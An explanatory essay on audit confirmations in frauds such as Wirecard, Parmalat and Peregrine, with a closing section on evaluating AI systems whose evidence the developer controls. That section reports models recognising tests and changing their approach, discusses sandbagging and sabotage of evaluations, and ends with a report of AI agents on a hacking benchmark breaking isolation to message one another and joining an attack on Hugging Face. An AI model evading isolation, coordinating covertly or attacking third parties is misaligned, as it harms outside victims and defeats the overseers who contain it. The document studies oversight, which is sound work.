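Payment by the client also can't explain why some auditors resisted. Parmalat was paying Deloitte when Deloitte refused to vouch for Epicurum. EY refused to sign Wirecard's accounts in 2020, and KPMG, whose investigation Wirecard also paid for, wouldn't confirm the revenue or the cash. But KPMG had less to lose than EY, because it had no earlier opinion on these accounts to defend and no yearly audit at stake, and its contract let it publish its report if Wirecard didn't.

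An auditor who had signed off on last year's accounts also had a reason to accept this year's that had little to do with future fees. EY could not doubt the trustee in 2018 without also doubting the letters it had accepted in 2016 and 2017. Each clean opinion made it harder for the firm to ask awkward questions, because the answers might show that it had been wrong for years.

At Parmalat, the division of work added to the problem, because Deloitte could assume that Grant Thornton had checked the money at Bank of America, and Grant Thornton could leave the opinion on the whole group to Deloitte. Phoning the bank would have taken either firm little effort. But Deloitte would have been openly doubting another large audit firm, and if Grant Thornton's partners were part of the fraud, they had a strong reason not to call.

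The penalties for carelessness were small by comparison. APAS fined EY €500,000, and German law capped what Wirecard could claim for negligence at €4 million per audit. Deloitte paid far more, $149 million, to settle over Parmalat, but that was more than three years after the company collapsed. A partner deciding whether to write to a bank had a much more immediate reason to avoid an argument with the client.

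## How much a document proves when the audited company delivers it

An audit partner deciding whether to write to a bank has to judge how much the letter already in the file proves, which depends mostly on how the letter got there.

### Five links

An evidence channel is the path a record takes to the auditor from the person or system that holds the information. For a bank balance, it has five steps: naming the custodian and its address, sending the question, answering it, carrying the answer back, and checking it. A company that controls any of the first four can often get a false answer into the auditor's file, though the auditor may still catch it in the fifth.

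The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, has a standard on confirmations, *AS 2310*, that covers all five. It has been in force since 2025 and, like the international rule, ISA 505, requires auditors to choose whom to ask and to control the request and the reply. Under AS 2310, auditors should also consider whether the person answering might favour the company, and judge whether the reply is reliable.

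| Link | Parmalat, 2003 | Wirecard in Singapore, 2016 to 2018 | Wirecard in Manila, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the custodian and its address | Bonlat named the bank; the source of the address is unknown | Wirecard named Citadelle, and EY treated it as the custodian in place of OCBC | Wirecard named the trustee and two banks |
| Who sends the question | Grant Thornton or Bonlat | EY, at least in 2016 | Unclear for the letters of March 2020 |
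| Who answers | A forger, allegedly in Parmalat's finance department | Citadelle's director, with wording from Wirecard managers | Reportedly a rogue bank employee |
| Who carries the answer | Allegedly Parmalat | Citadelle emailed some letters to EY and others to Wirecard | Unclear; EY passed scans to KPMG |
| Who checks it | Apparently nobody asked the bank until December | EY asked Wirecard about the trustee's denial, but never asked OCBC | KPMG refused to rely on the letters, and the banks' head offices disowned them |

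Parmalat may have controlled all of the first four links. Wirecard needed to control fewer, because EY had accepted the trustee as the party to ask. EY could then send and receive the letters itself and still get a false answer.

EY had made a similar mistake a year before the trustee's denial. Martin Wambach's team describes it in its report to the German parliament, Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021). PayEasy, a partner firm in the Philippines, supposedly owed Wirecard €62.5 million at the end of 2014, about 18 percent of everything customers and partners owed the group. In March 2015 EY's forensic staff tried to find out whether PayEasy existed, starting with an address Wirecard had supplied. A colleague in Manila went there and learned that PayEasy had moved out and nobody knew where it had gone. The companies register listed another address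 but had no information on whether the firm was still active, and the phone number on file was always busy.

EY then seems to have put the problem to Wirecard's managers. On 13 March someone signing as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Jan Marsalek to explain that the online register was out of date. Marsalek forwarded the email to Wirecard's finance chief three minutes later, and EY had it within half an hour. Rödl & Partner found no sign in EY's working papers that anyone had checked it. EY's own inquiries had raised a real doubt, and EY apparently let the client settle it by choosing whom to ask and delivering the answer.

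The PCAOB wrote in the Federal Register (2023) that its staff had seen other auditors accept confirmation replies without assessing whether they were reliable. It added that some frauds might have come to light earlier if auditors had made that assessment.

### The likelihood ratio

A confirmation letter supports a balance only if the letter would have been less likely to arrive had the balance been false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. As van Leeuwen and Hampson (2026) explain for forensic evidence, a ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of exactly 1 gives the auditor no reason to become more or less confident in the claim.

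*Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* recommends a closely related measure, the Bayes factor, for audits. Audit standards define evidence as anything that supports or contradicts the managers' claims, and the article argues that the usual statistical methods can't measure evidence in that sense.

The figures in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that 2 percent of balances of a certain kind are false, and that a genuine balance gets a confirmation 95 percent of the time, since some letters go astray. If the company controls the route, it can produce a confirmation for a false balance just as often. If the bank answers the auditor directly, a false balance gets a confirmation only 1 percent of the time, perhaps from a careless or bribed clerk. Out of 10,000 balances, 9,800 are genuine and 200 are false:

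| Route and result | Genuine | False | Chance that the balance is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company controls the route, confirmation arrives | 9,310 | 190 | 190 ÷ 9,500 = 2% |
| Company controls the route, no confirmation | 490 | 10 | 10 ÷ 500 = 2% |
| Bank answers directly, confirmation arrives | 9,310 | 2 | 2 ÷ 9,312 = about 1 in 4,700 |
| Bank answers directly, no confirmation | 490 | 198 | 198 ÷ 688 = about 29% |

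The likelihood ratio gives the same results more quickly. Before any letter arrives, the odds that a balance is genuine are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. On the route the company controls, the ratio is 95 ÷ 95 = 1, so the odds stay at 49 to 1. On the direct route, the ratio is 95 ÷ 1 = 95, so the odds rise to 49 × 95, or 4,655 to 1. If the bank doesn't confirm the balance on that route, the ratio is 5 ÷ 99, or about 0.05, and the odds fall to about 2.5 to 1.

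Most of the direct letter's value comes from the assumption that banks confirm only 1 percent of false balances, and nobody knows the true rate. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024), a paper on expert opinions in forensic science, shows how much a likelihood ratio should depend on validation data, which are results from cases where the right answer was known. Auditors have little such data for confirmations. Janvrin, Caster and Elder (2010), in *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process*, studied the SEC's enforcement cases, but these include only the frauds that somebody caught, so they can show how confirmations fail but not how often. If banks confirmed 10 percent of false balances, the chance that a directly confirmed balance was false would be about 1 in 470. That is ten times the chance in the example, but still well below 1 in 50.

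### More letters from the same source

When the ratio is 1, more letters add nothing. Under the American standard on audit evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor likewise can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

An auditor rarely knows who controls the route a confirmation takes. Suppose the fraudsters control it for one false balance in five, and the bank answers directly for the rest. A false balance then gets a confirmation 19.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 1%). The first letter lowers the chance that the balance is false from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 236. The second lowers it only to about 1 in 246, and further letters barely change it, because whoever arranged the first can arrange the rest. An auditor who treated the two letters as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios would put the chance at about 1 in 1,100.

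Letters from different people can also have a common source, and EY's files contained a sign that Senjo and the trustee, Citadelle, were connected. A 2016 background check listed R. Shanmugaratnam as secretary of Senjo Payments Asia, part of the Senjo group. He had also signed a balance confirmation for Citadelle on 25 May 2016. Rödl & Partner could tell from an identity number in the documents that this was the same man, but found no evidence that EY had followed this up.

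EY also looked for payments from the partners, which could have been a separate check. A statement from Wirecard Bank showed €23 million arriving on 30 December 2014, with a reference that seemed to mean PayEasy. The sender was a different company, in Singapore. EY noted that the payer was an unknown third party but, according to the working papers, did not pursue the matter further. The payment did little to support PayEasy's letter, because the statement came from the client's own bank and EY couldn't identify the payer.

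*Flexible categorization for auditing using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory* (2022) notes that some audit researchers prefer belief functions to ordinary probabilities. An auditor who is 60 percent confident in the route a letter took can treat the letter as 60 percent support for the balance and leave the other 40 percent undecided, instead of counting it as evidence of fraud. This may suit an auditor who has no basis for a starting figure like 2 percent. But it doesn't make repeated letters stronger evidence. Glenn Shafer explains in *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) that the usual rule for combining belief functions applies only to independent evidence, so dependent letters need a model of how they are connected.

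### When no confirmation comes

In the example, the bank's failure to confirm raises the probability that the balance is false from 2 percent to 29 percent. Most such balances are still genuine, so the auditor can't accuse anyone but has good reason to look further. Grant Thornton's three-month wait for a reply about Bonlat was evidence of this kind. It would have been weaker evidence if Bonlat had handled the posting, because a missing reply, like a letter, proves little when the company controls the route.

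How suspicious a missing reply should be also depends on how often honest people reply. Caster, Elder and Janvrin (2008) found in *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use* that confirmations can be good evidence that customers' debts exist, but that low response rates and respondents' mistakes limit their value. If only 60 percent of genuine balances were confirmed, a missing reply would raise the probability that a balance is fake to just 5 percent (198 ÷ 4,118).

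Under the PCAOB standard, if the bank sends its reply to someone else, the auditor should ask the bank to resend it directly to the auditor. A spoken answer counts as no reply, so the assurances that KPMG's investigators heard in the Manila branches would not have been confirmations under this rule.

In the audit for 2014, EY wrote to selected customers of Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary, who supposedly owed €11.3 million, and received confirmations for only 10 percent of that amount. For the rest, it accepted internal Wirecard memos from Marsalek. Meanwhile, three partner firms, which supposedly owed €128.4 million in total, confirmed their balances exactly.

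Such perfect replies should perhaps have worried EY. If real customers confirm 60 percent of the time and accomplices always do, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation is 0.6 for a real customer over an accomplice, and receiving one raises the probability of fraud from 2 percent to 3.3 percent.

### Authentic letters with false contents

Checking who wrote a letter guards against forgery, but not against a real author who lies, as Citadelle's director did. Caster and colleagues found both problems in the SEC's cases and list them separately, as failure to authenticate replies and as collusion between managers and customers.

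Suppose auditors caught every forgery, but for half of the false balances the person answering was part of the fraud. Auditors would then receive authentic confirmations for 100 of the 200 false balances, and the chance that a confirmed balance was false would be 100 ÷ 9,410, or about 1 in 94. Perfect authentication would reduce the original doubt by only about half.

The person who signs a confirmation may also not know whether it is correct. The director of Strategic Corporate Investments, for example, never checked the account. The PCAOB suggests that a blank form, on which the bank fills in the amount, may produce more reliable evidence than one that asks the bank to confirm a printed figure. This helps with careless signatories, but a dishonest one can still write in whatever figure the company has given him.

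Even a true answer is useful only if the auditor recognises what it means. Fukukawa and Mock (2012), in *Auditors' evidence evaluation and aggregation using beliefs and probabilities*, asked 48 experienced auditors to assess audit evidence, either as degrees of belief or as probabilities. The method made no significant difference to the average strength they assigned to the evidence, but for one item it affected whether they read the evidence as confirming or contradicting the claim. The likelihood ratio assumes that an auditor can at least tell confirming evidence from contradicting evidence, which EY failed to do with Citadelle's denial.

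### Most companies are honest

An auditor could object that the example treats every false balance as a fraud, when most are probably mistakes. An honest company whose bookkeeper has counted a transfer twice will pass on the bank's letter, even though the letter shows the mistake. Auditors can therefore catch mistakes using documents that the company delivers.

This is true, and the example can allow for it. Suppose 180 of the 200 false balances are honest mistakes and 20 are frauds. If the letters go through the company, about two of the mistakes and 19 of the frauds are still confirmed. A confirmation therefore lowers the chance that a balance is false from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 450, which makes it very useful. But nearly all the confirmed false balances are frauds, and the chance of fraud is about the same after the letter (19 in about 9,330) as before it (20 in 10,000).

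The PCAOB lets auditors use electronic records that a company received from outsiders. The auditors must find out how the company obtained and handled the records, and must test either whether the company changed them or the company's controls over them.

*A Framework for Assessing the Value of Management Inquiry* (1999) uses a Bayesian model to examine a weaker form of evidence, managers' answers to an auditor's questions. Answers from reliable managers had the most potential value when the risk of a misstatement was greatest. But if the auditor suspected fraud in the accounts, answers from top managers were worth little, because those managers might be responsible for it.

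It costs an auditor little more to send a letter directly than to let the company post it. Relying on the company's copy is easiest to defend for small balances, where even a fraud would do limited damage, but Bonlat's account was too large for that defence.

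## How confirmation practice changed, and which frauds still get through

Until 2025, the American standard on confirmations required auditors of listed companies to confirm debts with the company's customers, but not cash with its bank. The customer requirement dated from the McKesson & Robbins scandal. Many large audit firms told their staff to confirm cash anyway, as the PCAOB (2023) acknowledged when it rewrote the standard, AS 2310.

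### The new American standard

The SEC approved the new AS 2310 on 1 December 2023, and it applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, according to the PCAOB. For companies with a December year-end, the first audits under the new rule were of the 2025 accounts. Auditors finished most of those audits only in early 2026, so it is too soon to know whether they are catching more frauds.

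When cash is a significant item in the accounts, the auditor now chooses between sending a confirmation request to whoever holds the money and reading the holder's own records, for example by logging in to the bank's website with read-only credentials that the bank has issued to the auditor. The PCAOB added the second option after audit firms complained that its draft gave no alternative to confirming cash, and it considers the evidence at least as persuasive as a confirmation. It matters who issues the credentials, because if the client's finance director logs in and shows the auditor the screen, the client has chosen which web page the auditor sees.

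The auditor doesn't have to check every account, and chooses which ones to check based on what they know about how the company manages its cash. If cash is a significant risk and the auditor neither confirms it with the holder nor reads the holder's records, they have to tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit.

The auditor must still control the requests and replies and make sure the requests are properly addressed. The PCAOB notes that the addresses typically come from the company. One commenter on the draft thought that checking them wouldn't deter anyone determined to deceive an auditor. That is true of a company with an accomplice inside the bank, but some frauds depend entirely on a false address. The PCAOB kept the requirement and let auditors decide how to check the addresses.

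The new standard also restricted what the client's internal auditors may do. Under the old standard they could help with confirmations. They can still do some of the work, but they may no longer choose the items to confirm, send the requests or receive the replies. Many internal auditors objected that this cast doubt on their objectivity, while other commenters said that hardly any audit firms used them for these tasks. However, PCAOB inspectors had found audits in which company staff helped to send or receive confirmations.

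As an example of why confirming cash matters, the PCAOB's release cites the *Financial Times* report that EY had not checked Wirecard's cash with the Singapore bank. But the new duty covers cash held by any third party, and on paper the trustee, Citadelle, held Wirecard's cash. An auditor who wrote only to Citadelle could therefore claim to have complied.

Other parts of the standard weaken that claim. Auditors must consider anything they know about the confirming party's bias, and EY's files contained a document linking Citadelle's director to one of Wirecard's partners. The PCAOB also warns that if a restriction keeps an auditor from reaching one party and the auditor asks another instead, the restriction may cast doubt on the second party's answer. EY described such a substitution in its argument about Singapore's bank secrecy. Still, AS 2310 doesn't explicitly require an auditor to contact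 the bank directly instead of relying on a trustee.

### International and German rules

Wirecard's securities were not registered with the SEC, so American rules would not have governed its audit. The international rules have changed more slowly. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, discussed its first full draft of a revised ISA 505 in September 2026. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), it planned to review the consultation draft in December and open the public consultation in February 2027. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2028 as the target for the final text.

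The international standard still leaves it to the auditor whether to confirm a balance at all. Ciferi's *ISA 505 audit confirmation letters guide* explains that this decision falls under ISA 330, the standard on how auditors respond to risk. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 330 and to the standards on audit evidence and analytical procedures. Comments are open until 15 December. If the IAASB wanted an American-style duty to confirm cash, ISA 330 might be the more natural place for it.

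Ciferi also mentions a revised British version of ISA 505, in effect since December 2024. In the United States, auditors of unlisted companies follow the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Its new rules on confirmations take effect on 15 December 2028, according to CAalley, a news site for accountants.

Wirecard was only one reason for these changes. The PCAOB had asked for views on a new standard in 2009 and proposed one in 2010, but did not adopt it after some commenters called it too prescriptive. The IAASB's stated reasons for revising ISA 505 are new technology, new risks and the need for more scepticism. Wirecard may have influenced the revision, but these reasons would apply without it.

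Germany responded to the Wirecard scandal with a 2021 law, known as the FISG, that limited an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company. It also raised the cap on damages for ordinary negligence in such audits from €4 million to €16 million and removed the cap for gross negligence. But it left the handling of confirmations to the profession's own standards.

Rotation alone may not achieve much, because Parmalat's insiders got around Italy's rotation rule by moving the fraud to a subsidiary that the old auditor kept. Higher liability seems more promising, because a partner who might cost the firm far more than €4 million has a better reason to write to the bank, even if the client would rather they didn't.

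### Electronic confirmation

According to the PCAOB, many American banks, and a growing number elsewhere, now answer auditors only through an electronic platform. The auditor enters the account details, and the client authorises the bank to answer. The platform sends the request to someone registered to respond for that bank, who enters the balance or confirms the auditor's figure. The auditor then reads the reply on the platform.

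With paper letters, each auditor had to find the bank's address and decide whether the signature was genuine. A platform can do much of this once, when a bank registers, by checking that the institution is real and that the people who will answer work there. Every auditor who uses the platform then depends on that check, but the PCAOB doesn't prescribe how platforms should do it. If a platform's controls don't include validating addresses, the auditor has to validate them some other way.

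Under AS 2310, the auditor must also find out what controls prevent anyone from intercepting or altering messages on the platform, and whether they work. The auditor must consider whether the client could override those controls, perhaps because it owns part of the platform or does business with it. If the client could, the auditor must not use the platform.

Auditors often rely on a report by another accounting firm that has tested the platform's controls. If the report covers a period that ended months earlier, the platform may supply a shorter letter for the gap. The PCAOB has set no limit on how long that gap can be. The auditor therefore relies on a report about the platform instead of many confirmation letters that might be forged. This is usually safer, because a fraudster would have to corrupt a business that has no stake in his accounts and a great deal to lose if it were caught.

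But if Citadelle had registered on such a platform, its director could have sent the same false balances electronically. The platform would have correctly shown that the answer came from Citadelle.

### Satyam

Satyam was a large Indian technology company. In January 2009 its founder, Ramalinga Raju, confessed that ₹50.4 billion (about $1 billion) of the ₹53.6 billion in cash and bank balances on its books did not exist. According to a newspaper column excerpted by China Digital Times, Satyam's auditors, from the PricewaterhouseCoopers network, had relied on the company to provide the bank confirmations.

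If Satyam's auditors had written to the banks themselves, they would very probably have exposed the fraud, because the company would have needed an accomplice at each bank or a way to intercept the letters. The American standard in force at the time already required auditors to control requests and replies, so the auditors mainly needed to follow the existing rule.

The auditors may also have had evidence that should have stopped them. The PCAOB cites its 2011 case against Price Waterhouse, Bangalore, as an example both of auditors losing control of confirmations and of auditors failing to respond properly when confirmation evidence contradicted the books.

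### Peregrine Financial

Russell Wasendorf, the owner of the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, stole more than $215 million of its customers' money. Peregrine had a real account for this money at U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Wasendorf eventually claimed that it held more than $200 million, but its average balance from May 2005 was about $15.7 million. These figures come from the *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, filed against the bank.

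Wasendorf rented a post office box in Cedar Falls and passed it off as the bank's address. Peregrine's auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, let the company's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and its envelope, according to the CFTC (2013). She posted the request herself, but it went to Wasendorf's box. He then filled in a false balance and forged a bank employee's signature. The CFTC permanently barred Veraja-Snelling from practising before it.

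The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's own regulator, made a similar mistake. Its president told the Senate that the NFA had mailed requests to the same box in its 2010 and 2011 audits (Roth, 2012). It had taken the address from a letter that supposedly came from the bank.

In May 2011 one of these requests did reach the bank. According to the CFTC, a bank employee filled in the NFA's form with the true balance, $7.1 million, and sent it back. She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent that version to the NFA. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the false figure arrived by fax a few days after the true one.

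The NFA apparently accepted the fax, much as EY later accepted Citadelle's second letter over its first, and the fraud continued for another year. The NFA had less excuse than EY because the first answer it received came from the bank itself.

The NFA then began using an electronic platform, Confirmation.com. Fox (2012), who founded it, says that Wasendorf refused for months to authorise the request. When he gave in, the answer came within 24 hours and showed about $6 million instead of $220 million. The platform had removed the false address, but it still needed the client's permission, which let Wasendorf delay.

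Fox was selling the platform, and Roth's account gives it less credit. On 9 July 2012 Wasendorf attempted suicide and left a confession. The NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and get the manager to join a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million. Wasendorf may well have confessed because he could not intercept an electronic reply, but the NFA could have made the same phone call years earlier.

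Wasendorf also confessed to forging online bank statements, according to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*. This is a good reason for the bank, rather than the company, to issue the auditor's login.

The National Futures Association (2013) accepted 21 recommendations from an outside review of its Peregrine audits. They covered hiring, training and supervision, and called for more professional scepticism. That scepticism might have helped with the two contradictory answers of 2011, where a different address would not have.

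### Longtop

Longtop Financial Technologies was a Chinese software company with American investors. Its auditor, Deloitte's Chinese firm, had received confirmations directly from Longtop's banks, according to China Digital Times. During the audit for the year to March 2011, Deloitte decided to visit some of the banks again, according to its resignation letter, published by the accounting news site Going Concern. Bank staff said they had no record of certain transactions, and Deloitte heard that earlier confirmation replies were false. The ExP Group's *Is it acceptable for a client to hold your audit files* quotes these findings from the letter.

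Deloitte began a new round of confirmations on 17 May 2011. Within hours, Longtop's managers, including its chief operating officer, stopped it by telling the banks that Deloitte was not really the auditor, seizing documents, and threatening to keep Deloitte's staff on the premises unless they left their audit files behind, according to RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011). Deloitte still learned that Longtop lacked the cash it claimed and had significant unrecorded bank loans. Deloitte resigned on 22 May.

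A column reposted in *Latest stock market news from Wall Street* (2011) suggests that Deloitte first sought confirmations from local bank branches and then from the banks' head offices. This would explain why Longtop panicked, and would make it likely that branch employees had lied for the company. But the resignation letter says only that the earlier replies were reportedly false, which would also be true if someone had forged or intercepted them.

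If branch employees did lie, neither a correct address nor direct delivery could have protected Deloitte. An electronic platform would have helped only if the bank had registered head office staff to answer. KPMG's investigators ran into the same problem at the bank branches in Manila.

The managers' reaction was itself strong evidence of fraud. An honest company might complain about the cost of a second round of confirmations, but it has almost no reason to tell its bank that the auditor is an impostor.

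In October 2011, five months after Longtop, the PCAOB's staff warned auditors in emerging markets to consider whether a client could influence the person answering a confirmation request. The new standard, AS 2310, includes a similar duty. But the PCAOB rejected a suggestion that auditors should always write to a named individual, because auditors often don't know anyone at the bank. A request may therefore still go to an organisation, where a friend of the client may open it.

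### What enforcement cases add

These three frauds are famous partly because confirmations failed so badly. Janvrin and colleagues looked more broadly at the SEC's enforcement cases and found frauds that auditors might have detected by confirming more items, including large cash balances. The new duty to confirm cash addresses this directly. In other cases, managers asked the auditors not to confirm particular accounts, as McKesson's president did in the 1930s, or colluded with suppliers, customers or related parties.

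Caster and colleagues also found side agreements that companies had hidden from their auditors. They note that people who answer confirmations are more likely to notice errors in one direction. For instance, a customer has more reason to object to a bill that is too high than to one that is too low.

The PCAOB cites more recent examples, including five SEC cases from 2017 to 2022 in which companies had committed widespread fraud that proper confirmation might have exposed. It also cites four cases of badly designed requests, and eight in which auditors failed to assess replies properly or to follow up on problems. These cases are illustrations, so the counts don't measure how common each failure is, but the PCAOB does say that failures to assess replies or follow up were more frequent than badly designed requests. If so, rules about who sends and receives the letters deal with the smaller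 part of the problem.

The way audit firms assign the work may be one reason. According to the PCAOB's *Combating Corporate Fraud and Improving Audit Quality by Collecting Better Evidence*, teams typically gave confirmations to their least experienced members, and senior auditors had a low opinion of the procedure. A junior employee is unlikely to challenge a reply that agrees with the books, or to call a bank against the client's wishes.

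### Which links the reforms protect

| Reform | Links it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to confirm cash or read the holder's records | Sending the question, because the auditor can no longer simply leave it out | The auditor asks a trustee instead of the bank |
| Independent check of the address | Naming the custodian and its address | The address is right, but the person there is dishonest |
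| Keeping the client's staff out | Sending the question and carrying the answer | The auditor posts the letter to a false address, as at Peregrine |
| Electronic platform | The address, both deliveries and the identity of the person answering | A registered person lies, or the client withholds permission |
| Login issued by the bank | Answering and carrying the answer | The money is borrowed or belongs to someone else |
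| Duty to assess replies | Checking the answer | The auditor accepts a convenient explanation |

The first four links are now much better protected than they were in 2003, at least in American audits. Satyam's method and Wasendorf's post office box should fail against an auditor who follows AS 2310. Longtop's and Citadelle's methods might still work.

The fifth link is the hardest to protect with a rule. Under AS 2310, an auditor should generally look at evidence from outside the company before dismissing a difference between a confirmation reply and the company's books. An auditor in EY's position could not have relied on the Wirecard accountant's explanation that the trustee had meant only "direct cash". But Citadelle's second letter came from outside the company, and a careless auditor could have counted it as the required evidence.

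## Evidence about AI systems that passes through the developer

An auditor who doubts a company's papers can write to the bank, which keeps its own record of the balance. Most facts about an AI system have no such independent record. The developer trains the model, runs it on computers it owns or rents, and keeps the logs, so it is both the company being audited and the custodian of the evidence. An outside evaluator who wants to check the developer's claims usually has to ask the developer again.

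| Evidence | Who holds the original | Who selects and carries it | What someone could change or leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model that the developer serves | The developer | The evaluator writes the questions, and the developer's servers answer them | The version of the model, its settings and the filters around it |
| The developer's own test results | The developer | The developer chooses the tests and publishes the scores | Unfavourable tests, failed runs, the number of attempts |
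| Activity logs | The developer | The developer's staff search for the files and copy them | Files that the search missed, or entries that an AI agent altered |
| Incident records | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Each reports its own side | Incidents that nobody outside noticed, and the date of discovery |
| Training records | The developer | The developer, often as a written summary | What the training rewarded, and earlier bad behaviour |
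| Staff interviews | The employees, from memory | The developer lets the evaluator in and employs the witnesses | Who attends and what they may discuss |

This control gives a developer an opportunity to deceive an evaluator, but nobody has shown that a developer forged evidence in the cases below.

A bank also knows exactly how much it owes a customer, whereas a developer, like everyone else, has to test a model to find out what it can do. In the system card it published with GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI wrote that the model's results on hacking challenges were probably lower bounds, because better tools or prompting could raise them. A developer can therefore give an evaluator a wrong answer in good faith.

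### The wrong model on a leaderboard

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, which sends their questions to the developer's servers and returns the answers. They choose the questions, but they can't see which version of the model is answering.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, but it had submitted a different version to LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena wrote that Meta had customised the submitted version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer.

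LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) described the customised model's answers in them as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also ranked the downloadable version, which placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. A user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it 32nd.

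Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also reposted, did attribute the high score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models. But Meta did not warn readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. Although the answers and votes were genuine, people had voted on one model and readers took the score to describe another. Similarly, EY had authentic letters from a trustee when it needed confirmation from the bank.

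LMArena could settle the matter because Meta had published the model itself, so outsiders could run it and compare. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning only the developer and its partners can run them. Customers can repeat a test after release and complain if the scores don't hold up, but an evaluator who tests a closed model before release has nothing to compare it with.

Some evaluators now get much more access than a customer does. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safety restrictions. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. But METR got all of this through OpenAI's API, so it depended on OpenAI to connect it to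 the right model.

### Scores the developer reports

When a developer runs the tests itself, it also chooses the conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a fixed set of 477 programming tasks that it had validated on its own systems, taken from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In these and its other risk tests, it set the model to be more verbose than customers could make it, so an outsider could not have repeated the tests exactly. OpenAI disclosed the setting and warned that it can affect scores.

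The number of attempts matters too. An earlier OpenAI system, ChatGPT agent, had failed a simulated break-in on all 16 tries when OpenAI first tested it. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave it 30 tries, and it succeeded once. A developer that wanted to report a failure could stop early and still publish only true scores. OpenAI instead ran more tries and published a result that made its older system look slightly more dangerous.

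Outsiders can't repeat some tests. OpenAI asked GPT-5 to diagnose 20 problems from its own research, each of which had held up a major project for at least a day. The model scored 2 percent, the highest result so far. The questions draw on OpenAI's internal code and experiments, so readers have to take the figure on trust. Developers have good reason to keep such tests private, since a model may later train on anything they publish. But the tests closest to a developer's real work are therefore often the hardest to check.

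### What METR needed to know about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 in 2025. It estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours. This was reassuring only if the model had been trying, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. METR used an automated monitor to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, a manual check showed that the model sometimes recognised it was taking a test and changed its approach.

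Low scores would also mean little if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning, or had tools that made it far more capable. The evidence on both was in OpenAI's records and its employees' heads. METR therefore gave OpenAI a list of assumptions it needed to rely on, which it called an assurance checklist. The system card summarises the main ones:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
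|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information or otherwise mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not far better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotaging research | Its abilities fitted the trend in computing power, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
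| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

The answers increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR asked for similar assurances about OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and also asked whether the model had easy opportunities to sabotage evidence or security at OpenAI. In that evaluation, METR said it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true.

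Auditors also ask managers for written declarations. KPMG wanted one from Wirecard's board and never got it. A declaration is useful because someone at the company has to look for the answer, and a false one leaves a record that others can use against it later. Asking for one may well reveal an honest oversight, such as an internal tool that nobody thought to mention. But a developer that meant to deceive METR would have given the same answers, so declarations add little protection against deliberate deception.

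METR had other evidence, since the results followed the trend from earlier models and METR could read some of the model's reasoning. A developer hiding a much stronger model would have had to make both the results and the reasoning look ordinary. That seems unlikely for GPT-5, but these observations also came through OpenAI's servers.

The public then saw only part of the checklist. Sato, commenting for METR on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the redactions included the checklist's details and exact wording, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both state that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve them. Readers therefore depend on METR to object if a redaction matters.

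### The logs of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own with software tools, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

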